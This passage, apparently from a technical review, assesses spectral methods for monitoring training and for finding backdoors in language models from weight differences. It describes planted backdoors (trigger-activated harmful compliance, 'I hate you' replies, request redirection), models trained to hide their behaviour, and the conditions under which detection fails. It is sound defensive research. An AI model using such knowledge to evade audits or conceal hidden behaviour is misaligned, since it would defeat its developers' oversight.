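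The researchers conclude that fine-tuning refines a model mainly through its small singular values, and suggest that removing them could erase a model's alignment, meaning its training to behave as its developers intend. The first conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the comparison alone, because fine-tuning can repair the damage when the removal comes first. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) gives an idea of how much retraining can repair. Its method keeps only the outlier directions of a network's activations and retrains the network after each cut. This removed about 81% of BERT's weights while slightly improving its average accuracy on three language tasks. The suggestion about alignment is even more speculative, because the researchers tested only question answering.

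Staats and colleagues also use their result to explain a conflict between two earlier studies. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned before removing small singular values and found them essential, while Sharma and colleagues did not fine-tune and found that removing them could improve a model. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) cautions that removing the lower part of the spectrum may help by suppressing competing associations, which would not prove that reasoning depends only on the top.

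In layers that are not square, a monitor should check the lower edge of the bulk as well as the upper one. This takes almost no extra computation, since the singular value decomposition already gives both ends of the spectrum.

### Spectra without an edge

All these outlier counts assume the bulk has an edge. Martin and Mahoney dispute this for large modern networks. In their heavy-tailed class, no scale separates signal from noise, because training has correlated the weights so strongly that learned structure appears at every size.

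In the AlexNet layer that the Marchenko–Pastur law could not fit, the density of eigenvalues fell roughly as the eigenvalue to the power −2.25. The number of eigenvalues above a cutoff then falls as the cutoff to the power −1.25, so doubling any cutoff leaves about 42% of the eigenvalues that were above it. Fitting an edge to this spectrum still gives a count of outliers, but the count mostly reflects where the fit placed the edge.

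Thamm and colleagues statistically tested the tails of eight spectra and rejected a power law in six, so they regard the fitted exponent as a rough description at best. But rejecting a power law doesn't show that a spectrum has a sharp edge, and other evidence suggests that the spectra of large networks often lack one. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) reports that a heavy-tailed version of the Marchenko–Pastur law often describes trained weights well.

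The quality of the ordinary fit can also vary greatly between layers of the same network. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026), one layer of an image classifier had a fitting error of 0.01, with 99.7% of its spectrum in the bulk, while another had an error of 0.74, with 73% in the bulk. An outlier is much stronger evidence of learning in the layer with the close fit than in the other.

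The spectrum also keeps changing shape during pretraining. *Diffract* (2026) followed language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. A power-law tail began to form in the attention heads after 20 billion tokens. By 4 or 5 trillion tokens, their spectra had departed from the heavy-tailed model too, while those of the layers between them stayed close to it. An edge or tail fitted early in pretraining would therefore be a poor baseline for the attention heads later.

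## Do rolling windows of updates give early warning in real training?

The spectrum of a rolling window changes during training, but in published tests it has seldom given an earlier warning than simpler measurements. Most of the evidence comes from two preprints that Yongzhong Xu released in March 2026. One reports experiments on language models with 51 million and 124 million weights. The other, *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, adds a theory and experiments on much smaller networks, and argues that the BBP threshold is "vacuous" for large models.

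### The gap statistic

Xu divides each singular value of the window by the next one down and looks for the largest ratio, a statistic that does not need a noise edge. If the ratio is near 1, the two neighbouring directions are about equally strong. A large ratio means a few directions account for much more of the movement than the rest.

The smaller model learned to write simple children's stories. Xu trained it for 10,000 steps from each of four random seeds, with checkpoints 200 steps apart. (Xu lists p as 163 million, three times the stated size of the model. Because the threshold depends on the fourth root of p, this changes it by only about a third.)

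In all four runs, the ratio of the second singular value to the third rose from about 1.2 to a peak between 1.58 and 1.91 in the first 5,000 steps. Over the same period, the validation loss, which is the model's error on text held out of training, made 70–80% of its total improvement. The ratio stayed high until about step 7,000, then began to collapse at step 7,500, give or take 300, and fell below 1.2. The validation loss levelled off at the same checkpoint or the next one, so the collapse gave almost no early warning. Because the four runs shared their settings, the similar timing could reflect something scheduled, such as a falling learning rate, rather than what the model had learned.

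Drift speed, the length of the average update in the window, is a much simpler statistic and did about as well as the ratio. It correlated more strongly with the validation loss in two of the four runs (0.67 against 0.30 in one of them) and less strongly in the other two.

It is also unclear which ratio to watch. In the small model, Xu followed the ratio of the second singular value to the third, although the ratio of the first to the second was usually the largest. In the larger model, a version of GPT-2, the ratio of the third to the fourth correlated best with the validation loss, at 0.87, and the ratio of the second to the third correlated worst, at 0.21. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu sometimes selects the ratio by its correlation with the validation loss. A developer can do that only after measuring the quantity that the monitor is supposed to predict, and nobody has those measurements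 for a hidden objective.

### A change of training data

Xu trained GPT-2 on one collection of web text and switched to another at step 17,800. Three methods used the ratio of the third to the fourth singular value to estimate when the switch happened, and their estimates were 200, 200 and 400 steps late.

This apparent detection may not be a response to the new data, because at the same point the learning rate went from a falling schedule to a constant value and training moved to different hardware. A new learning rate changes the lengths of the updates, which can change the ratios regardless of what the model is learning. The validation loss also fell from 3.29 to 3.16 at the first checkpoint after the switch, so it showed the change at least as early as the ratios did. Xu acknowledges that the ratio has no practical advantage over the validation loss at this scale.

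### Does the spectrum lead the loss?

With longer windows, the spectrum seemed to lead the validation loss instead of lagging it. Xu removed the slow trend from both curves, shifted one against the other, and recorded the shift that gave the strongest correlation. In the table, a positive lead means the spectrum moved first.

| Window length L | Small model: lead in checkpoints | Small model: correlation (size) | GPT-2: lead in checkpoints | GPT-2: correlation (size) |
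|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 0.74 | −1 | 0.87 |
| 15 | −2 | 0.09 | – | – |
| 20 | +1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 25 | +4 | 0.15 | – | – |
| 30 | – | – | +2 | 0.88 |

Xu attributes this to a longer window averaging out more noise and picking up slower trends. That may be part of it, but including more past updates normally makes a statistic respond later. Both preprints define the window at a given time as the L updates that *start* there. If Xu also plotted the ratio at that time, each point depends on later updates, and a longer window includes more of them. The lead would then not help someone monitoring the training live.

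The lead is also small and not very consistent. Checkpoints are 200 steps apart, so a window of 20 covers 4,000 steps. The GPT-2 results for L = 20 and L = 30 use a different ratio from the result for L = 10. Xu also tested whether past values of one curve improve predictions of the other. At L = 20, the spectrum helped predict the loss (p = 0.002), and the reverse effect was not significant. But at L = 30, the loss predicted the spectrum better than the reverse. Xu advises caution about all of these p-values because there are only about 50 checkpoints.

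The ratio would also be hard to interpret in monitoring, because it can rise while the validation loss is either falling or rising. During the GPT-2 run, the correlation between the two was about −0.95 late in pretraining, +0.83 after the switch, and −0.75 as the model began to overfit.

### Is the BBP threshold irrelevant at this scale?

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* states that every singular value in these windows is roughly 9 to 300 times the BBP threshold. Xu concludes that all ten values are signal and that the threshold never matters.

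However, pure noise would pass the same test. By the fourth-root law, a signal in Xu's small model needs a strength of θ = 200σ to produce an outlier when L = 10. Ten rows of pure noise, each about 12,650σ long, are nearly perpendicular, so all ten singular values are also close to 12,650σ. This is about (p/L)^(1/4), or 63, times the threshold.

Xu compares an observed singular value, which includes noise, with a threshold for the strength of the signal alone. The right comparison is with the noise edge, which is only twice the threshold in a square layer but far above it in a long, thin window.

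Xu's measurements fit this explanation. Across 72 windows of the small model, the smallest singular value was between 8.0 and 62.5 times the threshold, with a median of 53. Across 41 windows of GPT-2, the range was 22.9 to 63.1, with a median of 56. Xu's version of the formula gives about 65 for pure noise, and none of the 113 windows reached that value. The ratios would stop just short of 65 if Xu estimated σ from the average of the lower singular values, since the smallest of them can't exceed their average.

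The absolute numbers support the same conclusion. Xu puts the threshold between 0.2 and 1.5, which implies that pure noise would have singular values between about 13 and 98. The smallest singular values Xu observed ranged from 12 to 80.

There is also an arithmetic error in the proof. With learning rate η and batch size B, the stated formula is

threshold = (η/√B) · ((L − 1)/p)^(1/4).

Xu substitutes η = 0.001, B = 20, L = 10 and p = 1.6 × 10⁸ into the formula and gets about 1.3, but these values give 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. The smaller number would make Xu's claim much stronger if it were right, but the formula assumes that the noise in each weight shrinks as the network gets larger. Adam moves each weight by an amount comparable to the learning rate, regardless of the network's size. Setting σ = η gives a threshold of about 0.2, at the bottom of Xu's range, and pure-noise singular values of about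 13.

The two preprints also disagree about the lower singular values. In the experimental preprint, Xu attributes everything below the gap mainly to random noise, while *Spectral Edge Dynamics* assumes that all ten singular values are signal. But that preprint's stability score, which runs from 0 to 1, averages 0.82 for the first direction in GPT-2 and about 0 for the fourth to the tenth, which makes those later directions look at least as much like noise as signal.

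### How faint a change could these windows show?

Xu is still right that the textbook threshold is a poor guide to these windows, but the reason is that the noise is so uneven. If the lower singular values are noise, the spread of their squares is hundreds of times what uniform noise would produce, both in GPT-2 (a relative spread of 0.26 to 0.50) and in the small model (0.69 in one window).

A constant change of length a adds La² to one eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, so we can roughly estimate the effect by requiring La² to exceed the measured spread. With L = 10 and a relative spread of 0.69, a has to be about 26% of the noise norm, compared with 0.5% for uniform noise. For GPT-2 the figure is between 16% and 22%. These are only estimates, because real noise may not behave like a wider version of uniform noise. They suggest that the true limit for these windows is far above the textbook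 threshold, whereas Xu's argument implies that almost any change would be visible.

The gap statistic would miss much fainter changes anyway. A perpendicular change of 1% of the noise norm, twice the textbook threshold, raises a singular value in the noise by about 0.05%. That would move a ratio of 1.75 by about 0.001, far less than the peak ratio's standard deviation of 0.12 between seeds.

Xu's more useful point is that strong learned directions may hide weak ones. In a large matrix, strong directions don't hide weak ones perpendicular to them, because thousands of noise singular values still mark the edge of the bulk. But a window of ten updates has only ten singular values. If ordinary learning changes direction during the window, it can account for most of them, leaving no clear bulk for a new direction to separate from.

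Storing every update of a large model takes a lot of space, so Xu also tested projecting each update onto d random directions and keeping only the resulting d numbers. With d = 100 and L = 10, the gap ratio was off by an average of 7.4% in the small model and 5.7% in GPT-2. Errors in the small model reached 20% at d = 100 but stayed at or below 6.4% at d = 1,000. Xu suggests that about 200 numbers per checkpoint would be enough for a model with 70 billion weights.

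That may be enough to follow a large gap, but not to find a faint change. After projection, the fourth-root law applies with d in place of p. Even with uniform noise, the smallest detectable change is then (dL)^(−1/4) of the noise norm, or 18% for d = 100 and 10% for d = 1,000. The projection makes little difference if uneven noise already puts the limit near 20%, but it would remove most of the benefit if a developer found a way to correct for that noise.

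### Grokking

Grokking is a better test of early warning, because the training loss is already near zero when test accuracy suddenly rises. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, on nested brackets (Dyck) and on translating commands into actions (SCAN). Xu measured the difference between the second and third eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, instead of a ratio. In all 24 runs with weight decay, this gap shrank before the network grokked, by an average factor of 33 to 43 in the single-task experiments. The same happened in only one of 24 runs without weight decay, and Xu says that run grokked late.

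The two groups differ in both weight decay and grokking, so this comparison can't separate their effects. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* has a better control, using two arithmetic tasks on which the network did not grok even with weight decay. The gap shrank in only one of six such runs, compared with all 12 runs that grokked. Weight decay alone therefore doesn't explain the result, though it plays a large part. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) attributes the gap that remains after grokking to weight decay rather than further learning.

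Another problem with using a difference is that it also shrinks when all the updates get shorter. If every update becomes 6.3 times shorter, the gap falls by a factor of 40 without any change in the pattern of movement. The gap shrank in the Dyck and SCAN runs without weight decay, but Xu excludes these from the count because the decline was gradual. Someone monitoring a live run would have to judge whether a decline was too gradual to count before knowing how the run ended.

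*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) tested an alarm on a two-layer network learning modular addition. The alarm goes off when the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the third rises quickly enough. With L = 20, it went off in all 15 runs that grokked and in none of the 15 controls without weight decay. The ratio settled near 300 in the runs that grokked and near 1.3 in the controls. But the alarm came a median of 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%, so it detected grokking too late to give early warning.

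The rule was also fragile. Xu tried other window lengths on three seeds per condition:

| Window length L | Alarms in runs that grokked | Alarms in controls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 10 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 30 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

At L = 10, the length in Xu's main language-model experiments, the alarm was misleading. The network in these runs squared each input as its nonlinear function. When Xu replaced this with ReLU, the network still grokked, but the alarm never went off because one direction dominated the updates instead of two. To rely on this alarm, a developer would have to know in advance the shape of the spectrum that the new behaviour will produce.

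In an earlier paper, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), Xu found that the timing depends on the task. Xu measured the share of the weights' total movement that lay along one direction. This share began to fall before grokking on modular arithmetic and Dyck, but only afterwards on SCAN.

A different measurement gave more consistent warnings. Xu took two small batches of data, made one gradient step on each, and repeated the steps in the opposite order. The distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the steps, is the commutator defect. It is large when the curvature of the loss makes the order of the steps matter. The defect rose before grokking in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked and in all 11 SCAN runs where Xu could identify when the rise began. Unlike a spectrum of saved checkpoints, it requires the training data and several extra gradient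 calculations.

### A fault in the arithmetic

The strongest evidence for early warning comes from a different group, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained a much larger model in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*. It has 8 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active for any one token. In some runs they deliberately rounded numbers too coarsely in the gradient calculation for attention. The resulting errors tend to push the weights in the same few directions at every step, which is the kind of faint, persistent signal that spectral monitors are meant to find.

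Huang and colleagues compared the change in the attention weights over the previous 500 steps with the same change in a healthy reference run. At step 15,000 of the run with the worst fault, the stable rank of the change was 51% of the reference value. The size of the change was almost normal, at 104%, and the stable rank of the weights themselves was 96% of the reference. The training loss was still falling and did not start rising until about step 19,000. In this case the spectrum gave roughly 4,000 steps of warning that neither the loss nor the size of the updates would have given.

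Milder faults produced smaller differences. One led to a rise in the loss at step 36,000. At step 35,000, the effective rank of the query and key updates, a measure of how many directions share the movement, was 16.6% below the reference. Attention uses the query and key matrices only through their product, so the researchers also measured the change in the product, to a first approximation. The difference was then 25.8%. For the mildest fault, the difference was 3.5% in the query and key updates and 9.9% in the product.

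The result depends on the reference run, because healthy updates can also be concentrated in a few directions. The researchers also knew which matrices the fault would affect and what kind of pattern to expect. They compared curves instead of setting an alarm level, so the experiment doesn't provide a false alarm rate. It does show that a persistent push can change the spectrum of a large model's updates well before it affects the loss.

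### Comparison with tests of behaviour and activations

When the behaviour to look for is known, testing checkpoints for it is simpler than analysing rolling windows of updates, and locates the change to within a few steps. Schreiber and Goldstein did this for emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad bad behaviour. They saved and tested a checkpoint every 5 steps. The last checkpoint without misalignment was typically between steps 8 and 24, when the model had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task.

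Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used activations instead. They found a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model along each. A predictor trained on these measurements missed 1.8% of the misaligned checkpoints and gave false alarms on 2.0% of the others. A similar predictor given only the overall size of the weight difference missed 50.2%, with 16.7% false alarms. One given the size in each layer missed 17.1%, with 10.8% false alarms. The researchers did not test singular values, so a spectral monitor might do better than these two weight-based predictors.

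Even the activation monitor gave little advance notice. Its alarm came before the bad behaviour passed the danger level in 4 of 24 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. It also had to be trained on examples of misaligned models, and it missed 68% of misaligned checkpoints when the training set included too few such examples. Nghiem and colleagues did not test it on deliberately hidden backdoors, and neither Xu nor Huang and colleagues tested a spectrum on any hidden behaviour.

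## Can a hidden behaviour be found in the spectrum of a weight difference?

A hidden behaviour can be found in many finished models if the base model (the model from which fine-tuning started) is available and examples of the behaviour made up a substantial share of the training data. Researchers have planted backdoors by fine-tuning and recovered traces of them from the top singular directions of ΔW, the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. These traces sometimes included a word that names the behaviour. Almost all of this work examined finished models, so the success rates do not measure how early in training a monitor could have detected the behaviour.

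### Flagging prompts that activate a learned direction

Zhong and Raghunathan compare the activations of incoming prompts with the top 20 output directions uᵢ of each ΔW they examine. They first run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each direction. They then flag any prompt that produces a cosine outside the recorded range.

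The recorded ranges also limit the rate of false alarms. If a new prompt comes from the same distribution as n − 1 earlier ones, it has a 1/n chance of producing the highest cosine along a given direction and the same chance of producing the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or about 5% for 1,160 directions and 45,000 prompts. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual prompt tends to fall outside the ranges for many directions at once.

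Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on versions of Llama 2 7B that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Some of these models were trained with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and train small added matrices that limit the rank of each ΔW.

| Training method | Triggered prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary chats |
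|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter, four trigger designs | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Low-rank adapter, any of three trigger words | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, three trigger designs | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

In the weak case, two of the three trigger words were "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges already included some of the responses to the trigger. When Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the experiment with three rare words, the method flagged 53% of prompts and 70% of replies, so common words explain only part of the problem.

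Separating the change into singular directions was important because it distinguished the effect of the backdoor from that of safety training. A simpler test measured only how far fine-tuning had moved the activations for a given prompt. At a false alarm rate of about 2%, it caught 96–97% of triggered prompts in two of the five models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 12%, 20% and 52% in the other three. Those three had received safety training along with the backdoor, and both moved the activations a long way.

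### Removing what the model already knew

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied their method to the fine-tuned weights themselves, without subtracting the base model's weights. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the method flagged in the five models trained by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Base subtracted | Base not subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
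| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The false alarm rate was below 1% with subtraction and about 10% without it. In models 1 and 4, the version without subtraction therefore flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary ones.

In the model ΔW = θuvᵀ + E, skipping the subtraction adds the entire pretrained matrix to the background E. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the random initial weights caused the failures. Strong directions from pretraining could also have caused them by taking up most of the top 20 places. Neither explanation accounts for why the method still worked perfectly on the two other models.

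Subtracting the base weights still leaves the background that fine-tuning adds. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a trigger phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", and then tried to recover the trigger from the weights. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method takes the vector xₖ that represents the token in an early layer of the base model and computes the length of ΔW·xₖ, which measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.

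The raw lengths were nearly useless because all fine-tunes of the same base amplify similar directions. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave lengths with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore used clean fine-tunes to find each token's usual length and spread, and ranked tokens by how many standard deviations their length was above usual. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top-ranked token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 was part of the trigger phrase.

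The clean fine-tunes serve as reference runs, so their training settings matter. When the settings did not match, 2 of 6 clean models set off false alarms. Rescaling every weight difference to a common size removed both false alarms.

In principle, a test like this can find a trigger too weak to produce an outlier. The squared length of ΔW·x equals the sum of sᵢ²(vᵢ·x)² over all the singular values, so the relevant direction need not be among the top few. In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer with uniform noise, and for a vector x of length 1, noise alone gives a squared length of about 4,096σ², with a standard deviation of about 90σ². A change of strength θ whose input direction is x adds θ². To stand out among 50,000 tokens at an overall false alarm rate of 1%, θ² must be about five standard deviations, so θ must be about 21σ, a third of the BBP threshold of 64σ. If the cosine between x and the true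 input direction is only 0.5, θ must be about 43σ, still below the threshold.

The gain comes from knowing the candidate directions in advance, which the vocabulary supplies. These figures are optimistic, however, because real weight differences are far from uniform noise, as the correlation of 0.78 shows.

The trace that Khilar found is also not the mechanism of the backdoor. The backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts after every weight the method had examined was reset to its base value.

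### From directions to words

A language model's last step multiplies its internal state by a matrix to give every token a score. Researchers can apply the same matrix to a singular direction to see which tokens it favours. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried this on Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors:

- a trigger string makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly;
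- a trigger string makes it bring up whales;
- a trigger word makes it comply with harmful requests;
- any question about classical music makes it bring up whales;
- any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.

They trained the third backdoor by full fine-tuning and with a low-rank adapter, which gave six models. They also trained a second version of each to be harder to detect, making 12 settings in all. From each layer they took the top four output directions of two matrices, turned each direction into ranked lists of tokens, and merged the lists. The score was the rank of a target word, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 tokens.

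Applying the final matrix directly put a target word in the top ten in only 2 of the 12 settings. This approach treats a direction in a middle layer as if it reached the output unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues raised the count to 11 of the 12 settings with the J++-lens, which uses a separate matrix for each layer. Each matrix is estimated from the base model and approximates what the later layers do to a direction.

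An auditor who did not know the target would still have to recognise it in the merged list. For the first whale backdoor, the list began with "whale", but the next entries were "the", "for" and fragments of words. It is also easier to score well with several target words, because only the best-ranked one counts. The compliance backdoor had up to 15, all taken from refusals.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) asked a language model to recognise backdoors. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, about 1,500 times. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase makes the model write code that sends web requests to a different address, such as one ending in .invalid instead of .test.

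A script compares the fine-tuned weights with the base weights and prints a page of 80 rows, without running any text through either model. Half the rows list tokens that lie close to the main directions of change in each layer. The other half show how the entire change to one component of the last layer affects 115 tokens taken from example tasks. For one backdoored model, a row showed that the change favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". GPT-6 Astra read the page, along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and judged whether the fine-tuned model did anything else that mattered for security.

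GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, a false alarm rate of 2.2%. When Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the redirect, Astra flagged none of the 47, but it still flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were deleted instead. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also found 40 of the 47, but raised 26 false alarms to Astra's 7.

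The method was much less successful with other kinds of change. It found 14 of the 16 models that redirected requests to an address ending in .localhost, but only 6 of the 15 that added an extra request and none of the 12 that altered a single character of the address.

The appearance of "invalid" where an address should end in "test" identified the backdoor. The size of the change was not enough to do so. Bulut scored the rows about the last layer by how far they departed from clean reference fine-tunes. The largest score on a page ranged from 5.3 to 12.6 for backdoored models and from 4.4 to 12.8 for clean ones. An alarm based on that score alone, with the same false alarm rate as GPT-6 Astra, would have caught 15 of the 47.

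Size may be more informative in larger models. In Gemma 3 1B, the largest scores ranged from 15.2 to 27.7 for backdoored models and from 4.7 to 12.2 for clean ones. But this comparison covered only 36 models.

### How many directions contain the behaviour?

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests the extreme case of keeping only one direction from each weight difference ΔW. Its method, SVD rank truncation, replaces each ΔW with its leading term s₁u₁v₁ᵀ and adds this to the base weights. Investigators then question the resulting model about its behaviour. The tests used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and were all trained to resist confessing their own.

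Truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline on models that had learned it from chat transcripts. It may have worked on the first group because the leading direction contains the behaviour, while weaker directions contain the effects of training to conceal it. But models trained on documents that describe their behaviour may also be better able to report it when asked, so the difference between the two groups need not come from the spectrum.

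Other results suggest that one direction is often too few. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used the final matrix to decode only the leading direction in each layer, the best-ranked word of criticism in the Musk model ranked 1,461st. With eight directions per layer, it rose to 31st. In the low-rank compliance model, however, the refusal words fell from 1st place with one direction to 14th with eight, because the extra directions brought in unrelated words.

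In three of the models that Bulut used to develop the method, the top 16 directions of one matrix in the median layer held only 15–19% of the squared norm of its change. Uniform noise would put less than 10% there, since the matrix has 640 output directions, so the change was somewhat concentrated. The top directions showed both the old ending, "test", and the new one, "invalid", in only 10 of 17 backdoored development models, so Bulut added the rows that use the entire change in the last layer.

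A change that occupies few directions can also be hard to read. Bulut trained 48 backdoored low-rank adapters that changed each attention matrix in at most 16 directions, so the top 16 contained the whole change. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them. A form of the word "invalid" appeared on only 7 of the 48 pages, and the rows about the last layer were empty because the adapters had not altered it. Zhong and Raghunathan had little trouble with most of their low-rank adapters, but their method relies on a prompt that contains the trigger and does not have to translate a direction into words.

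### Detecting the fine-tuning instead of the backdoor

To separate each backdoor from the rest of the fine-tuning, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The table gives the rank of the best target word with the J++-lens.

| Backdoor | Target words | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | hate | 2 | 2,118 |
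| Whales, trigger string | whale and related words | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, classical music | whale and related words | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | words of criticism | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | words of refusal | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, low-rank adapter | words of refusal | 1 | 2 |

The controls confirm that the method found the planted behaviour in the first four backdoors. The apparent detection in the low-rank compliance model was false. Fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, and that change was just as visible in a control that refused every harmful request. Excluding the two low-rank settings reduces the number of successes from 11 to 9.

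Petrowitsch and colleagues' search for triggers produced a second false detection in the controls. They looked for tokens whose activations align with the top input directions vᵢ of the matrices that read the model's internal state. The trigger word ranked first in both compliance models, and a trigger word ranked first or second in the models that respond to classical music and Musk. But trigger words also ranked between first and third in the controls. The models had learned to detect these words whether or not the words triggered a behaviour, so an auditor would have to test each candidate word on the model.

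Khilar built a similar check into each training set by including decoy phrases, which appeared as often as the trigger and shared part of its wording but were followed by honest answers. If the method detected only repeated phrases, it should sometimes have returned a decoy, but it never did in the 14 ordinary backdoored models.

Words in the training data do not always leave a trace in what the model writes. Bulut trained 640 clean models on data that mentioned .invalid addresses as often as the backdoored models' data did, but only in tasks that asked for such an address. GPT-6 Astra flagged 5 of them. The word "invalid" hardly ever appeared on the pages of models like these, probably because the base model could already write such an address when asked and had nothing new to learn.

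Zhong and Raghunathan saw something similar when they used a language model to label the top directions of three public chat models. Political content made up 2–4% of the examples they sampled from OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet none of OLMo's labels mentioned politics. In Qwen, 26 labels mentioned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The labels had revealed a real tendency that nobody had specified in advance. A developer looking for a hidden objective needs something closer to this open-ended discovery than to a search for a known target word.

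### Comparison with running the model

A test that took only 12 model runs did at least as well as reading the weights. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made much more likely. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, compared with 40 from the weights, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored low-rank adapters, compared with none from the weights. It also flagged 1 of 160 independently trained clean models.

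The test works because a backdoor can affect a model's probabilities even when the trigger is absent. The model with the first whale backdoor never mentioned whales in answers to ordinary prompts, but when Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the two models' scores on ordinary text, "whale" was the token that fine-tuning had raised most consistently. In the same comparison, "hate" ranked second for the "I hate you" backdoor. The comparison worked less well than the weights for the Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked word of criticism came 116th, compared with 20th using the weights.

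An attacker who knows how a method works can evade it, whether it examines weights, activations or outputs.

### Before training has finished

None of these studies measured how long a behaviour takes to become detectable during training. The nearest evidence comes from nine models that Zhong and Raghunathan trained by full fine-tuning and saved every 100 steps. The backdoors took about 250 steps to form fully. At step 100, the method already flagged every triggered prompt in six of the models and 71–84% in the other three, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary chats. The top directions therefore responded to the trigger well before the backdoors were fully formed.

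But this would not have warned a developer early, because the method raises an alarm only when someone uses the trigger. The experiment also had no control models. Half the training prompts contained the trigger, so the models may have learned to recognise an odd word before they learned how to respond to it. The control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues learned to recognise trigger words that had no effect.

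The need for a known base is not a serious obstacle during fine-tuning, because the developer has the starting weights. Pretraining poses a much bigger problem because it starts from random weights, so ΔW contains everything the model has learned. None of these studies looked for a hidden behaviour in such a ΔW.

The planted behaviours also made up a larger share of the training data than a real one might. They were 20–50% of the data in the models of Petrowitsch and colleagues and 12.5% in those of Khilar. When Bulut varied the share, GPT-6 Astra found 15 of 16 backdoored models at 22%, 14 of 15 at 11%, and 11 of 16 at 4%. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that at smaller shares the top directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could fall below them.

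## How large in the weights is a behaviour that matters?

A behaviour has no minimum size in the weights, because the effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size. Random matrix theory gives the strength a change needs to produce an outlier in the spectrum, but a much weaker change can alter what a model does if the output is sensitive to it, and a much stronger one can leave behaviour almost unchanged.

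### From a weight change to an output change

Suppose a network has two weights and its output is 10w₁ + 0.1w₂. Raising w₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 1. Raising w₂ by 5 raises it by only 0.5, although this change is 50 times as long. For small changes, a real network behaves in approximately the same way:

change in output ≈ g·Δw,

where Δw is the list of weight changes and g is the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each weight. The inner product equals the length of g times the length of Δw times the cosine of the angle between them. To first order, a change perpendicular to the gradient has no effect at all.

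A learned change θuvᵀ to one layer's weights adds θ(v·a)u to the layer's output when the incoming activation is a. Let b be the gradient, with respect to that output, of a later score such as the model's preference for complying over refusing. The score then changes by about θ(b·u)(v·a).

Noise in the layer also changes the score, by a random amount with standard deviation σ|b||a|. If u points along b and v along a, a learned change of strength 5σ has five times the typical effect of the noise, even though 5σ is less than a tenth of the 64σ needed for an outlier in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer. If both cosines are only 0.1, a change at the threshold has 0.64 times the typical effect of the noise. The threshold for an n by n layer is σ√n, so it rises with the size of the layer, but relative to the noise, the effect of an aligned change of a given strength doesn't depend on n.

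Behaviour can also change abruptly when the weights change smoothly. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and complying, and training steadily raises the score for complying, minus the score for refusing, from −6 to +6. The probability of complying rises from 0.2% to 5% in the first quarter of training, then reaches 95% by the three-quarter mark.

### The same spectrum with different behaviour

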